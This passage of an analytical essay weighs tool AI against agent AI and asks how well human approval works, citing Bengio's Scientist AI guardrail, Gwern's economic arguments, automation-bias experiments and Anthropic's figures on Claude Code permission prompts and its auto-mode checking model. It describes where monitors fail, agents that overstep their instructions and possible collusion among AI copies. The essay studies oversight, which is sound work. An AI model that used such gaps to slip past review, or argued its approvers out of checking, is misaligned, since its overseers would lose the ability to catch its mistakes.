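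The design also answers some of the objections from 2012. Each query has one correct probability, given the theories and the data, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader. A real system would only approximate that probability, though Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power. Users could avoid self-fulfilling predictions by asking about an imaginary world in which the AI does not exist or has no influence. The hospital would then learn how likely a patient was to die if no doctor saw the prediction.

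Armstrong's problem with summaries remains, however. The manager will see the risk of late cancer diagnoses only if someone asks about it.

Bengio and colleagues also intend the Scientist AI to serve as a guardrail for agents that other people build anyway. Before an agent changed a patient's dose, for example, the guardrail would estimate the probability of harm and block the change if it exceeded a set limit. The guardrail resembles the automatic limits that regulators require in trading. Using the Scientist AI alongside agents differs considerably from Karnofsky's plan, in which tools were an alternative to agents. Bengio has good reason to plan for agents. In the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, he attributes their rapid progress partly to the commercial value of automating human tasks.

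Tallinn's loop would still work with the Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach a goal, then have other software carry out the answers. They propose that another copy of the AI screen the questions and answers for danger, but an owner who wants an agent can leave that copy out. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures alone cannot remove the risk, and that laws and international treaties would also be necessary.

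Critics doubt that the AI would stay free of agency even without such a user. The LessWrong commenter raymond d argued that a sufficiently powerful system would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that errors in its picture of the world could have the same effect as lasting goals. He also thought that asking the AI about imaginary worlds would fail if copies of it colluded. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* questions whether an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself, and argues that a successful Scientist AI would probably have the same alignment failures as an agent.

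Bengio's main answer to the worry about accidental agency is a counting argument. In a talk titled *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he argued that predictors with hidden agency make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by chance. This is reassuring only if training does not favour them. Even if only one predictor in a billion has hidden agency, training could still find it if it fits the data slightly better than the rest. The argument also does not cover agency that people create on purpose, as when a hospital connects the predictor to its drug pumps.

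## Why would agents outcompete tools?

A hospital that connects a predictor to its drug pumps has turned a tool into an agent, presumably because it expects to save money or lives. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argued that the owner of almost any tool would have a similar reason to do this. He argued that agents have an economic advantage because they produce results without waiting for a person. He also argued that they are more intelligent, because a system that can choose its actions can choose what to study and what to compute.

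The claim that agents would be more intelligent than tools was more unusual than the claim that they would be more profitable. A cautious hospital could keep its tool and accept higher costs if agents were only more profitable, but if they are also more intelligent, it would get worse medical advice too.

Gwern uses "want" figuratively in his title. He argues that the pressure to turn tools into agents comes from the people who buy and design the software. Armstrong had argued instead, in *Tools want to become agents*, that a tool's best plan would often be to make itself an agent.

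### People want results

Gwern argued that advice can be a substitute for the result people want, so they will drop it when someone offers them the result. A driver who asks for directions, for example, wants to arrive and might prefer not to drive at all. A trader has little use for even excellent advice about a share that is worth buying for only a few microseconds.

The argument that agents would outcompete tools is convincing for chores, where the user already knows what result they want. It is less convincing where people find out what they want by choosing. A couple who commission a house may need to reject three designs before they understand their own taste, and software that immediately built the first design would not help them. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, similarly argues that in design generally,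 finding out what people want is part of the designer's job, so human oversight adds value instead of getting in the way.

Gwern's main commercial example is YouTube. The site used to recommend videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next. It then switched to a system trained by reinforcement learning, which also accounts for how a recommendation affects what the viewer does later. The research's lead author called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said the system could "lead the users toward a different state".

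The example supports Gwern's view that planning ahead is profitable. But it is not evidence about the value of removing human approval, because nobody at YouTube approved individual recommendations before the switch either.

### How a person limits a machine's speed

Gwern's argument about removing people relies on Amdahl's law, which also explains why human code review is a growing bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose an online shop's software takes five minutes to gather the records for a refund request and propose a decision, and a clerk then takes five minutes to check it.

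Call the clerk's share of the original time p, and suppose the software becomes s times as fast. The time per refund, as a fraction of the original, is then:

p + (1 − p)/s

The whole process is therefore 1/(p + (1 − p)/s) times as fast as before. As the software improves, (1 − p)/s shrinks towards zero but p stays the same, so the speedup can never exceed 1/p. If p = 0.5, even software that takes no time only doubles the speed.

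If the shop removes the clerk, only (1 − p)/s remains. Dividing the time with the clerk by the time without her gives the gain from removing her:

1 + sp/(1 − p)

With p = 0.5, this is simply 1 + s, so it grows as the software gets faster:

| Speed of the software | Time with the clerk | Clerk's share of that time | Time without the clerk | Gain from removing her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 min | 50% | 5 min | 2 times |
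| 10 times faster | 5 min 30 s | 91% | 30 s | 11 times |
| 100 times faster | 5 min 3 s | 99% | 3 s | 101 times |

The clerk works exactly as fast as she always did, but the shop gives up much more speed by keeping her. (Gwern gets one detail slightly wrong. He writes that perfecting a step that takes 10 percent of the time can raise output by at most 10 percent, when the limit is 1/0.9, or about 11 percent.)

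In his example, a person causes half of a trading program's delay, so the program can never run more than twice as fast as it does now while that person stays in the loop. He thought this made Knight Capital's losses unsurprising, because a high-frequency firm could not be profitable with many people in its loops. This explanation fits the case poorly, since Knight's staff had time to stop the system but no clear rule for doing so.

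Amdahl's law describes how long one refund takes. If the shop cares only about how many refunds it completes in a day, it can hire more clerks, and is then limited by their wages instead of their speed. It could also have the clerk check only one refund in 20. With the faster software, 20 refunds would take 20 × 30 seconds plus the clerk's five minutes, which is 15 minutes, or 45 seconds each. That is about seven times as fast as checking every refund, and someone still looks for faults, but the shop has delegated the other 19 decisions.

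Better software also weakens the case for keeping the clerk, even when nobody is in a hurry. Suppose her five-minute check costs $3, the software is wrong in 2 percent of cases, and each mistake costs $500. If she catches every mistake, her check saves $10 per refund on average, so the shop should keep her. If a better version of the software is wrong in only 0.2 percent of cases, her check still costs $3 but saves only $1 on average.

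This calculation changes if a mistake can be enormous. If each refund carries a one in 10,000 chance of losing $1 million, preventing that loss is worth $100 per refund. Gwern accepted that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the danger of someone hacking a whole fleet of machines might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he thought the pressure to adopt them would always be there. He also doubted that people catch most of a good machine's mistakes, and cited chess teams in which the human had become the weaker partner.

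### Why choosing makes a system smarter

The argument about intelligence uses "action" in a very broad sense. For Gwern, a program acts whenever it makes a choice that affects what it computes or learns, and he found such choices at every level of modern AI:

- Within a single calculation, a network can use "attention" to concentrate on the parts of its input that matter. When it translates "bank" in a sentence about fishing, it can give extra weight to the word "river".
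- During training, a program can choose which examples to practise on. One that is learning to read handwriting might spend more time on the 4s and 9s that it confuses.
- In active learning, a program asks for new data. If it has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat, it can request more cats.
- In architecture search, a program designs another network. It might train versions with 10, 20 and 50 layers and keep the one that performs best.
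- In an environment, a program can learn from the results of what it does. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It then played against itself and tried positions that had never appeared in those games, which took it from professional to superhuman level.

Active learning shows most clearly how large the gain can be. Suppose an engineer wants to know the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a seal fails, to within one degree. If she fixes her plan in advance, she has to test every whole degree, which takes 99 tests. If she chooses each test after seeing the last result, she can start at 50 and, if the seal holds, try 75 next. Each test halves the range, so seven tests narrow it to 100/2⁷, or about 0.8 degrees. In general, the number of tests falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε), where ε is the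 error she will accept as a fraction of the range.

Few real problems are this simple. A seal that fails only some of the time at a given temperature, for example, would need many more tests. But the reason for the gain still applies widely, because most data is routine and a program learns almost nothing from one more ordinary example.

Data collected from people also has gaps, because competent people avoid terrible mistakes. A Go program trained only on human games may play badly against an opponent who copies all its moves, since hardly anyone in the data tried that. For some skills, passively collected data is nearly useless. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip a cup, so even a large collection of random movements may contain no successes to learn from. An arm that can repeatedly test and improve its best attempt will eventually succeed.

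These methods are harder to build and can need far more computing power, and Gwern called reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". He still expected it to win in the end because it was the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

### Can an agent always act as a tool?

Gwern also gave a short proof, which he called trivial, that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to only answer questions, and then it behaves exactly like a tool. The things a tool can do are therefore a subset of the things an agent can do, so the best agent can match the best tool when other actions are useless and do better when they help.

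The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and developers may not find either. If an employer adds 90 people to a strong shortlist of ten, the best applicant can't be worse than before. But an employer with time for only ten interviews may well hire someone worse. Similarly, training an agent involves searching a larger set of possible behaviours, so the same budget covers a smaller share of them.

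Gwern explicitly assumed that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and looks far enough ahead for the benefits of exploring to exceed the losses. The proof also requires a measure of success that includes everything the owner cares about. A translation program with access to the web can ignore the web when it doesn't help, but a badly trained one might copy an error from a website or send a confidential document to a stranger. A measure of accuracy alone would not include the leak.

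Gwern acknowledged that a reader could accept the proof and still believe that agents and tools are equally intelligent. His conclusion therefore depends on the evidence that actions help, and on what kind of actions they are.

### From choosing data to acting in the world

Nearly all the actions in Gwern's list take place inside a computer, so a developer can use a great deal of agency in training and still deliver a tool. A translation program that gives extra weight to "river" gains no power over anyone. An architecture search can produce a network that only answers questions. AlphaGo made its practice moves on simulated boards, and a person placed its stones when it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

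The weakest point in the argument is that its evidence shows that choosing data and computations makes a system better, while its conclusion is about systems that act in the world without approval. Gwern replied that many layers, rather than one sharp boundary, separate a program from its environment, and that the more layers a program can model and control, the more it can do.

Gwern used Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, to show how blurred the boundary between tools and agents is. Drivers follow its routes and so change the traffic it measures next, sometimes making an area more congested. Gwern assumed that Google also ran constant experiments on its users to increase use of the service and advertising revenue. He called the result a "secret agent", designed as a tool but with a hidden goal and real effects on the world.

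Google Maps is a tool with great influence, but it would not necessarily give better directions if it also drove the cars. A driver can ignore the route, and Google can still learn from what happens.

Acting in the world probably improves learning when no simulation is good enough. An AI that searches for new drugs will learn faster if it chooses which compounds the laboratory tests. That doesn't require autonomy, because a scientist can approve each choice. If an experiment takes two weeks and approval takes an hour, skipping approval would save about 0.3 percent of the time. But a program that could open 500 web pages in ten minutes to research a question would take almost 52 minutes if a person spent five seconds approving each page.

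Amdahl's law therefore applies to learning as well. A system that doesn't need approval learns faster only where waiting for approval takes up much of the time. Where it doesn't, a tool that requests the data it needs can learn almost as well as an agent that collects the data itself.

### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, thought there was little practical reason to build a general agent. Customers pay for particular tasks, such as translating a contract or designing a spacecraft, and no single task requires every ability. AI could also develop new services, so a growing collection of them could eventually do everything an AGI could, without any one system pursuing goals of its own. Developers could test each component separately and have independent systems check one another's work.

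Drexler's position is closer to Gwern's than it appears from Gwern's links, which list Drexler's report as an argument that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. The services in Drexler's model include agents with limited tasks, such as self-driving cars. He objected to a single general agent that rewrites itself and pursues open-ended goals. A system that shoots down missiles without approval would fit his model, so his argument gives little reason to dismiss the worry that people will delegate one task at a time.

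Drexler also addressed the claim that people slow everything down, at least for research on basic AI technology. He distinguished three roles for people. Participants work inside the process and may delay it, guides set its objectives and assess the results, and monitors watch for danger and can intervene. Guidance and monitoring can happen outside the fast part of the process, so they need not slow it down. In the shop, the clerk would write the refund policy and look for suspicious patterns instead of approving each request.

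Drexler separated tactical decisions in competition from strategic ones. He agreed that the need for speed would push people to give AI direct control of missile guidance and financial trading. But he argued that leaders have time to think about strategy. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though that strategy provides for an immediate counterstrike. He also argued that an AI that can make excellent decisions can offer a leader excellent options. He expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless someone forced them out.

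This is a strong answer to the idea that competition will soon put an AI in charge of a company or a country. It is weaker where fast decisions add up to a strategic one, as when two fleets' automatic responses start a war that neither government chose. Drexler also conceded that so many people wanted to build AGI that someone probably would unless others actively prevented it.

In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), Eric Drexler reviewed his earlier predictions. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but a single large language model, trained on huge amounts of text, could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He thought the world still looked more like his services model than like a world of general agents, but he now believed that general agents might be easier to build than he had assumed and were likely to be developed.

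### Does prediction do the heavy lifting?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, used the same language models to challenge the part of Gwern's argument about intelligence. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he compared himself with Olga Liashchuk, a strength athlete who can carry a 300-kilogram yoke for 24 metres. Barak is much weaker, but with a forklift he could lift more than she can. The forklift adds strength without having any aims, and he thought a language model could add intelligence in the same way.

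Barak's main evidence was how developers used their computing power. GPT models learned mostly by predicting the next piece of text in a fixed collection. He estimated that this stage accounted for 99.9 percent of the computation, with the rest going to further training that turned the predictor into a useful chatbot. He also gave a practical reason for relying on prediction. Training a large model takes an enormous number of small adjustments, too many for the model to act and wait for a reward before each one.

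Barak expected people to build agents on top of predictors, and he did not claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits. He thought that if many agents drew on the same predictor, a world of competing agents would be more likely than a world dominated by one, though not necessarily safer. One reader replied that a predictor is very easy to turn into an agent and that competition would encourage people to do it.

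The share of computing power is an imperfect measure of what each stage contributes, because a stage that uses little of it can still be essential. Developers have also put much more computing power into reinforcement learning since 2023, so the 99.9 percent figure describes an earlier generation of models. But Barak's central observation still holds. Language models acquired most of their broad knowledge from text that people had already written, without choosing that text or taking any actions.

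### What happened after 2019

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early language model, a month after Drexler's report. For the next few years, the most capable general systems were text predictors. This counts against the strong form of Gwern's claim about intelligence, since he had expected systems that learned only from fixed data to fall behind. But the models also depended on attention, the most basic kind of action on his list.

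Predictive models turned out to be easy to turn into agents. Gwern had thought the danger of agent-like behaviour inside a tool was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, released in 2020, could imitate agents after training only on text. In 2023 a program called AutoGPT put a GPT model in a loop, much as Tallinn had imagined twelve years earlier. Developers then gave their models web browsers and the ability to run code, and used reinforcement learning to train them on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

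By 2025 the large companies were openly selling agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to user demand and investor excitement, much as Gwern does. It also argues that longer tasks require an AI to take more initiative.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this length by how long a task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes about an hour. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the figure was about five hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in 2026, and METR considers measurements beyond that unreliable with its current tasks.

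Reinforcement learning probably contributed a good deal to this progress, which supports a modest version of the argument about intelligence, that practice at acting makes a model better at long tasks. But much of that practice took place in controlled environments on the developers' own computers. It is still unclear whether an AI also becomes more intelligent by acting freely in the world. Testing this would require comparing two copies of a model with the same computing power, one of which had to wait for approval before acting.

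The economic half of the argument has held up better. Developers had excellent tools and turned them into agents within a few years, for the reasons Gwern gave. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that showed activity by coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. But agents have not driven out tools, since many people on Anthropic's chat website still work through tasks with the model.

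How long people let agents work is a better measure of delegation than what the agents can do. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, examined Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Over three months, the longest stretches the agent worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, according to Anthropic's update on the findings. The increase was smooth across new versions of the model, which suggests that greater ability alone did not cause it. After mid-January the longest stretches became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggested this was because the number of users had doubled and people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

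The typical delegation lasted only about 45 seconds, as Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, pointed out, and that had hardly changed in months. Even the longest one in a thousand lasted only about 42 minutes. These times are not directly comparable with METR's five hours, which measures how long a person would need for the task rather than how long the agent worked. An agent may finish five hours of human work in much less time.

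Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better model would produce both changes, so fewer interventions may not have caused the higher success rate. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) concluded that models could handle considerably more autonomy than people were giving them. On Gwern's account, people could therefore gain by intervening less.

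## Does a person who must approve every decision stay in control?

Someone who approves every decision may believe she is in control long after she has stopped checking what she approves, whereas people who choose to intervene less know that they have given something up. Sotala and Yampolskiy made this argument in a part of their survey headed "Oracles will become authorities". The owners of an oracle AI formally make every decision, but if they come to act on its answers routinely, the AI is making the decisions in practice.

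In 2016 Sotala listed this loss of control as a separate route to AI control, alongside escape and voluntary release, because the AI stays confined and nobody decides to give it authority. He thought it most likely once the AI had worked for a while and people had found it trustworthy. On this account, good performance creates the danger because it gives people less and less reason to check the AI's decisions.

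### Five things a reviewer may lack

Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that people in the loop might lack the time, opportunity, motivation, intelligence or confidence to verify an AI's advice. Suppose a city council has an officer who must approve or reject an AI's recommendation on every claim for housing benefit:

- She lacks time if 100 claims arrive in an eight-hour day, which leaves her less than five minutes for each, and reading a file properly takes 20.
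- She lacks opportunity if her screen shows the recommendation and a short summary but not the applicant's bank statements.
- She lacks motivation if approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written explanation.
- She lacks intelligence, in the sense meant here, if the AI detects fraud from a pattern across thousands of accounts that she cannot follow.
- She lacks confidence if she notices something odd, but the AI turned out to be right the last ten times she doubted it.

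The council could solve the first three problems by paying for more officers, a better screen and a simpler form. Money helps less with intelligence and confidence, because the gap between the officer and the AI widens as the AI improves. Her lack of confidence may also be reasonable. If the AI was right all ten times, she should trust it more than she did, but she still cannot tell which case it will get wrong.

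The engineer Mary Cummings reports in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that operators of the American Patriot missile defence system had only ten seconds to veto the computer's choice during the Iraq war. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in that war.

### Doctors, officials and soldiers

Sotala and Yampolskiy took their first example from Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn, who wrote in 1992 about a medical program called APACHE. A former employee of the company behind APACHE explains in InformationWeek's *Can Critical Care Analytics Overcome Ethics Concerns?* that the program measured how ill adults in intensive care were. It then predicted how likely they were to die, how long they would stay and what resources they would need. Doctors could use these predictions when deciding whether further treatment was futile.

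APACHE's designers recommended using it only for consultation. Friedman and Kahn worried that as doctors came to trust the program, they would begin to act on its recommendations automatically, and that a colleague who disagreed would find its authority increasingly hard to challenge. Eventually, they thought, the program might in effect determine the decision.

Using APACHE to decide whether to turn off a patient's life support would be a misuse even if its predictions were accurate. Cummings points out that people generally regard it as good at predicting results for groups, not for individuals. If it gives each of 100 patients a 95 percent chance of dying, about five will live, and the score does not show which five. Cummings also thought that such a program could act as a "moral buffer", allowing staff to feel that the computer had made the decision. The worry is plausible, but neither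 she nor Sotala and Yampolskiy name a hospital where this happened.

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky observed in 2011 that modern officials often follow procedures to the letter because they would be blamed if they used their own judgment and were wrong. Sotala and Yampolskiy added that obeying an AI would be an even better way to avoid blame.

Suppose the benefits officer suspects that a recommendation is wrong. If she follows it and it is wrong, her manager mostly blames the software. If she overrides it and it was right, her manager blames her ten times as much as for following a wrong one. To minimize the blame she expects, she should override the AI only if she thinks it is more than ten times as likely to be wrong as right, which means being about 91 percent sure it is wrong. If her manager blamed her equally for both mistakes, she would only need to be more than 50 percent sure.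 She can therefore end up approving a recommendation she thinks is probably wrong.

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen described robots that try to locate enemy snipers and point them out to soldiers. If soldiers trust such a robot and fire wherever it points, they are arguably carrying out its orders. Giving the robot its own gun would then only "dispense with the formality" of having a person pull the trigger.

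Human approval is more than a formality if soldiers still look before they fire. A soldier who sees a photographer with a long lens at the window can hold his fire, while an armed robot that had mistaken the lens for a rifle would shoot. Requiring approval is therefore worthwhile if people catch a reasonable share of such mistakes. Psychologists had spent decades studying how often people catch them, but writers on AI risk made little use of the results.

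### Missing a fault and obeying a wrong instruction

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a factory can make its operators' work harder. They must watch for rare faults, but people cannot concentrate for long on a display where little happens. In an emergency they must take over, using skills that have faded from lack of practice. She also argued that if a factory uses a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, an operator asked to check its decisions can judge only whether they look acceptable.

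In a study published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick directly tested for automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid when other available evidence shows it is wrong. They distinguished two errors it can produce. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not signal it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

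In the experiment Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, eighty students each completed eight simulated flights lasting a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had a computerized aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

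There were 100 events in all. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on the other six.

| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.4 (41%) | 0.2 (3%) |
| Correct, of the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions (65 percent), although an accurate gauge or map in front of them showed the opposite. Cummings overstated this result by writing that they "almost always" followed wrong instructions. All but one student followed at least one, but fewer than a quarter followed all six.

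The aid still helped overall, with about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about six fewer on the others. But this counts every event equally. If one of the missed events were an engine fire, a net gain of five correct responses would not make up for it.

The students also underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average they guessed that it was right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. They had heard that the aid was fallible and believed it, but they usually followed its advice anyway. A warning that an AI "can make mistakes" may therefore affect people's opinion of its advice more than whether they follow it.

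Airline pilots made the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

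Omission and commission errors need different remedies. When the aid gives a wrong instruction, the person can check the gauges before following it. But if the aid misses a problem, she can catch it only by checking everything continually, which is the work she expected the aid to save her. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, training people specifically about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

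Human approval is a weak defence against advice that leaves something out. A reviewer can investigate a strange recommendation from an AI, but if the AI's summary omits a danger, as in Armstrong's problem with summaries, nothing on the screen prompts her to look for it.

In a 2010 review of the field, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed both errors largely to where people direct their attention, especially when several tasks compete for it. They found that experts were susceptible as well as novices, and that simple practice did not fix the problem. So a council could not expect long experience to protect its officer from these errors.

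### When the reviewer does harm

Even an attentive reviewer can become a liability if the machine improves and she does not. Gwern used advanced chess, in which teams of people and computers compete, as an example. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. From the late 1990s, players below grandmaster level left most of the play to the computer and contributed by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because a person on the other side made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mainly prepare opening moves before the game.

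Suppose a program plays 50 poor moves in every 1,000. Its human partner corrects half of them but also replaces 1 percent of the good moves with worse ones. He corrects 25 moves and spoils about 10, so he helps the team. If a better program plays only 10 poor moves in 1,000, he corrects 5 and still spoils about 10, so the team would do better without him even though he plays as well as before.

Chess favours the machine more than most work does, because its rules define winning and the human player has no information about the position that the program lacks. But a benefits officer may know that a landlord forges leases when the AI's data doesn't include this. Gwern extended his point to airliners, where he thought it unclear whether a human pilot makes flights safer, since human error now causes most accidents. Accident figures, however, leave out the crashes that pilots prevent. Skitka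 told Aviation Today that nobody could program for every contingency.

### One wrong recommendation in a thousand

The problem gets much worse when errors are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 of the AI's recommendations on housing benefit is wrong, and the officer reviews 100 a day. On average, she approves 999 correct recommendations, or two weeks' work, between errors. She has a 37 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of going two weeks without seeing an error and a 5 percent chance of going six weeks. Between errors, a careful officer and one who approves everything without reading it produce identical results, so their manager can't tell them apart and the careful officer gets no reward for her care.

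Now suppose she stays alert. She objects to 90 percent of the wrong recommendations, and she mistakenly objects to only 1 percent of the correct ones. Over 100,000 recommendations, about four years' work, this produces:

- 100 wrong recommendations, of which she stops 90
- 99,900 correct recommendations, of which she objects to 999

Only 90 of her 1,089 objections are justified, or about one in 12. If the council investigates each objection for 20 minutes and always reaches the right answer, it spends 363 hours, or about four hours for each error it prevents. That may well be worthwhile. But if her objections are final, she removes 90 errors and creates 999, so the total rises from 100 to 1,009. To reduce the number of errors, she would have to object to fewer than one in 1,100 correct recommendations.

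The result also depends on how much harm each mistake does. If a wrong approval ruins someone and a wrong objection only delays a payment by a day, even this many false alarms could be acceptable. For the same reason, letting a reviewer pause a decision is usually safer than letting her replace it with her own. But after investigators have told her eleven times out of twelve that the AI was right, she will probably start to ignore her own doubts.

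### How programmers supervise coding agents

Coding agents provide some of the best recent evidence, because people approve their actions one at a time and the software can record every answer. By default, Claude Code used to ask its user for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97 percent by August 2026.

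Many users avoided the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them. At some time, 62 percent of users had either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. About half had written rules that let some of these commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

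A 97 percent approval rate does not prove that people have stopped checking. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of all commands. Finding out whether people still check requires showing them commands they should reject.

Anthropic commissioned a test of whether people reject dangerous commands when asked to approve them. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study, and during each session it replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run the command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent when it appeared after the tester had answered 50 or more prompts.

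Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which another AI model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent, and missed six that people had caught. Requiring approval from both a person and auto mode would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

These are a company's own figures, published to justify a change to its product. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so a bad command would have done them no harm. But they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. The figures would have to be very wrong for most people to have been reviewing these prompts properly, but independent researchers would need to repeat the test before anyone relied on the exact numbers.

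An automatic check also has to deal with rare errors. Anthropic's check starts with a quick, deliberately overcautious filter that flags 8.5 percent of ordinary actions. A slower second step re-examines only the flagged actions and cuts the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4 percent. However, the two steps together miss 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, compared with 6.6 percent for the filter alone. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about one block in 92 would be justified with the filter alone, and about one in six with both steps. The false alarms do less damage than the benefits officer's, because the agent can usually try another way to do the task.

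The check also does not receive the agent's explanations of its own actions, so the agent cannot use them to win approval. A human reviewer normally reads those explanations, and even an attentive one could be persuaded by them.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. This resembles what Wallach and Allen predicted for the sniper-detecting robot. People first approved nearly everything, and the company then treated their approval as a formality it could replace. Anthropic also had a commercial reason, since business customers who used auto mode completed about 25 percent more code submissions. But more productive programmers may have been quicker to adopt auto mode, so it may not have caused the difference.

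Users who stop approving individual actions may still be supervising. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users relied on automatic approval more but also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed ("on the loop"). This could be a better use of their attention than answering a hundred prompts, if they notice the important errors in time.

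### Can oversight be designed to work?

A law requiring a person to approve each decision would not by itself make that person pay attention. But organizations can change what they ask reviewers to do, and some changes are better supported by evidence than others.

Adding a second reviewer may not reduce errors. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss faults and to obey wrong instructions. If two people each missed 41 percent of faults independently, both would miss the same fault only 17 percent of the time. But people tend to make less effort when they share responsibility, and both members of a crew may rely on the same aid. Cummings therefore recommended involving as few people as possible in each decision.

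Holding reviewers responsible has had mixed results. Cummings describes an experiment in which people who had to justify their strategies and results on simulated flights made fewer errors of both kinds and performed better overall. Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed similar demands on airline pilots and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots tend to do both. It is therefore unclear whether an employer can produce this effect in people who don't already feel accountable.

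A council could also check a random sample of decisions thoroughly instead of checking all of them badly. Sampling is a good way to detect a change in the AI's overall error rate, but it is likely to miss a rare disaster. If investigators examine 1,000 of the 100,000 recommendations, they can expect to find one error and have a 37 percent chance of finding none. If an update raises the error rate to 2 percent, they can expect to find 20 and will know that something has gone wrong. Because sampling leaves 99 percent of errors undetected, it suits mistakes that the council can correct later.

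Planted errors can keep reviewers alert. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention a proposal to test whether an AI is trustworthy by mixing questions with known answers into the real ones. The same method can test the person. If the council added two false recommendations to the officer's work every day, she would meet an error daily instead of once a fortnight, and her manager would learn how many she caught. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. But designers can plant only errors they have thought of, so a reviewer might become good at spotting those and still miss a new kind.

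Organizations can also save human review for the decisions that matter most. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 percent of its permission requests. This suggests that people pay more attention when they see fewer requests and each one concerns something they care about. The difference is weaker evidence about safety, since a programmer may reject a plan because she wants a different feature. Anthropic recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

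That advice works only if someone can tell in advance which decisions are high-stakes. An instruction to clean up old files may look routine, but the agent could apply it to the only copy of a customer database. In auto mode, the checking model does most of this sorting. After it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions manually. But if it misclassifies a dangerous action as safe, the action goes ahead without the user being asked.

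## Who would free an AI out of principle, trust or desperation?

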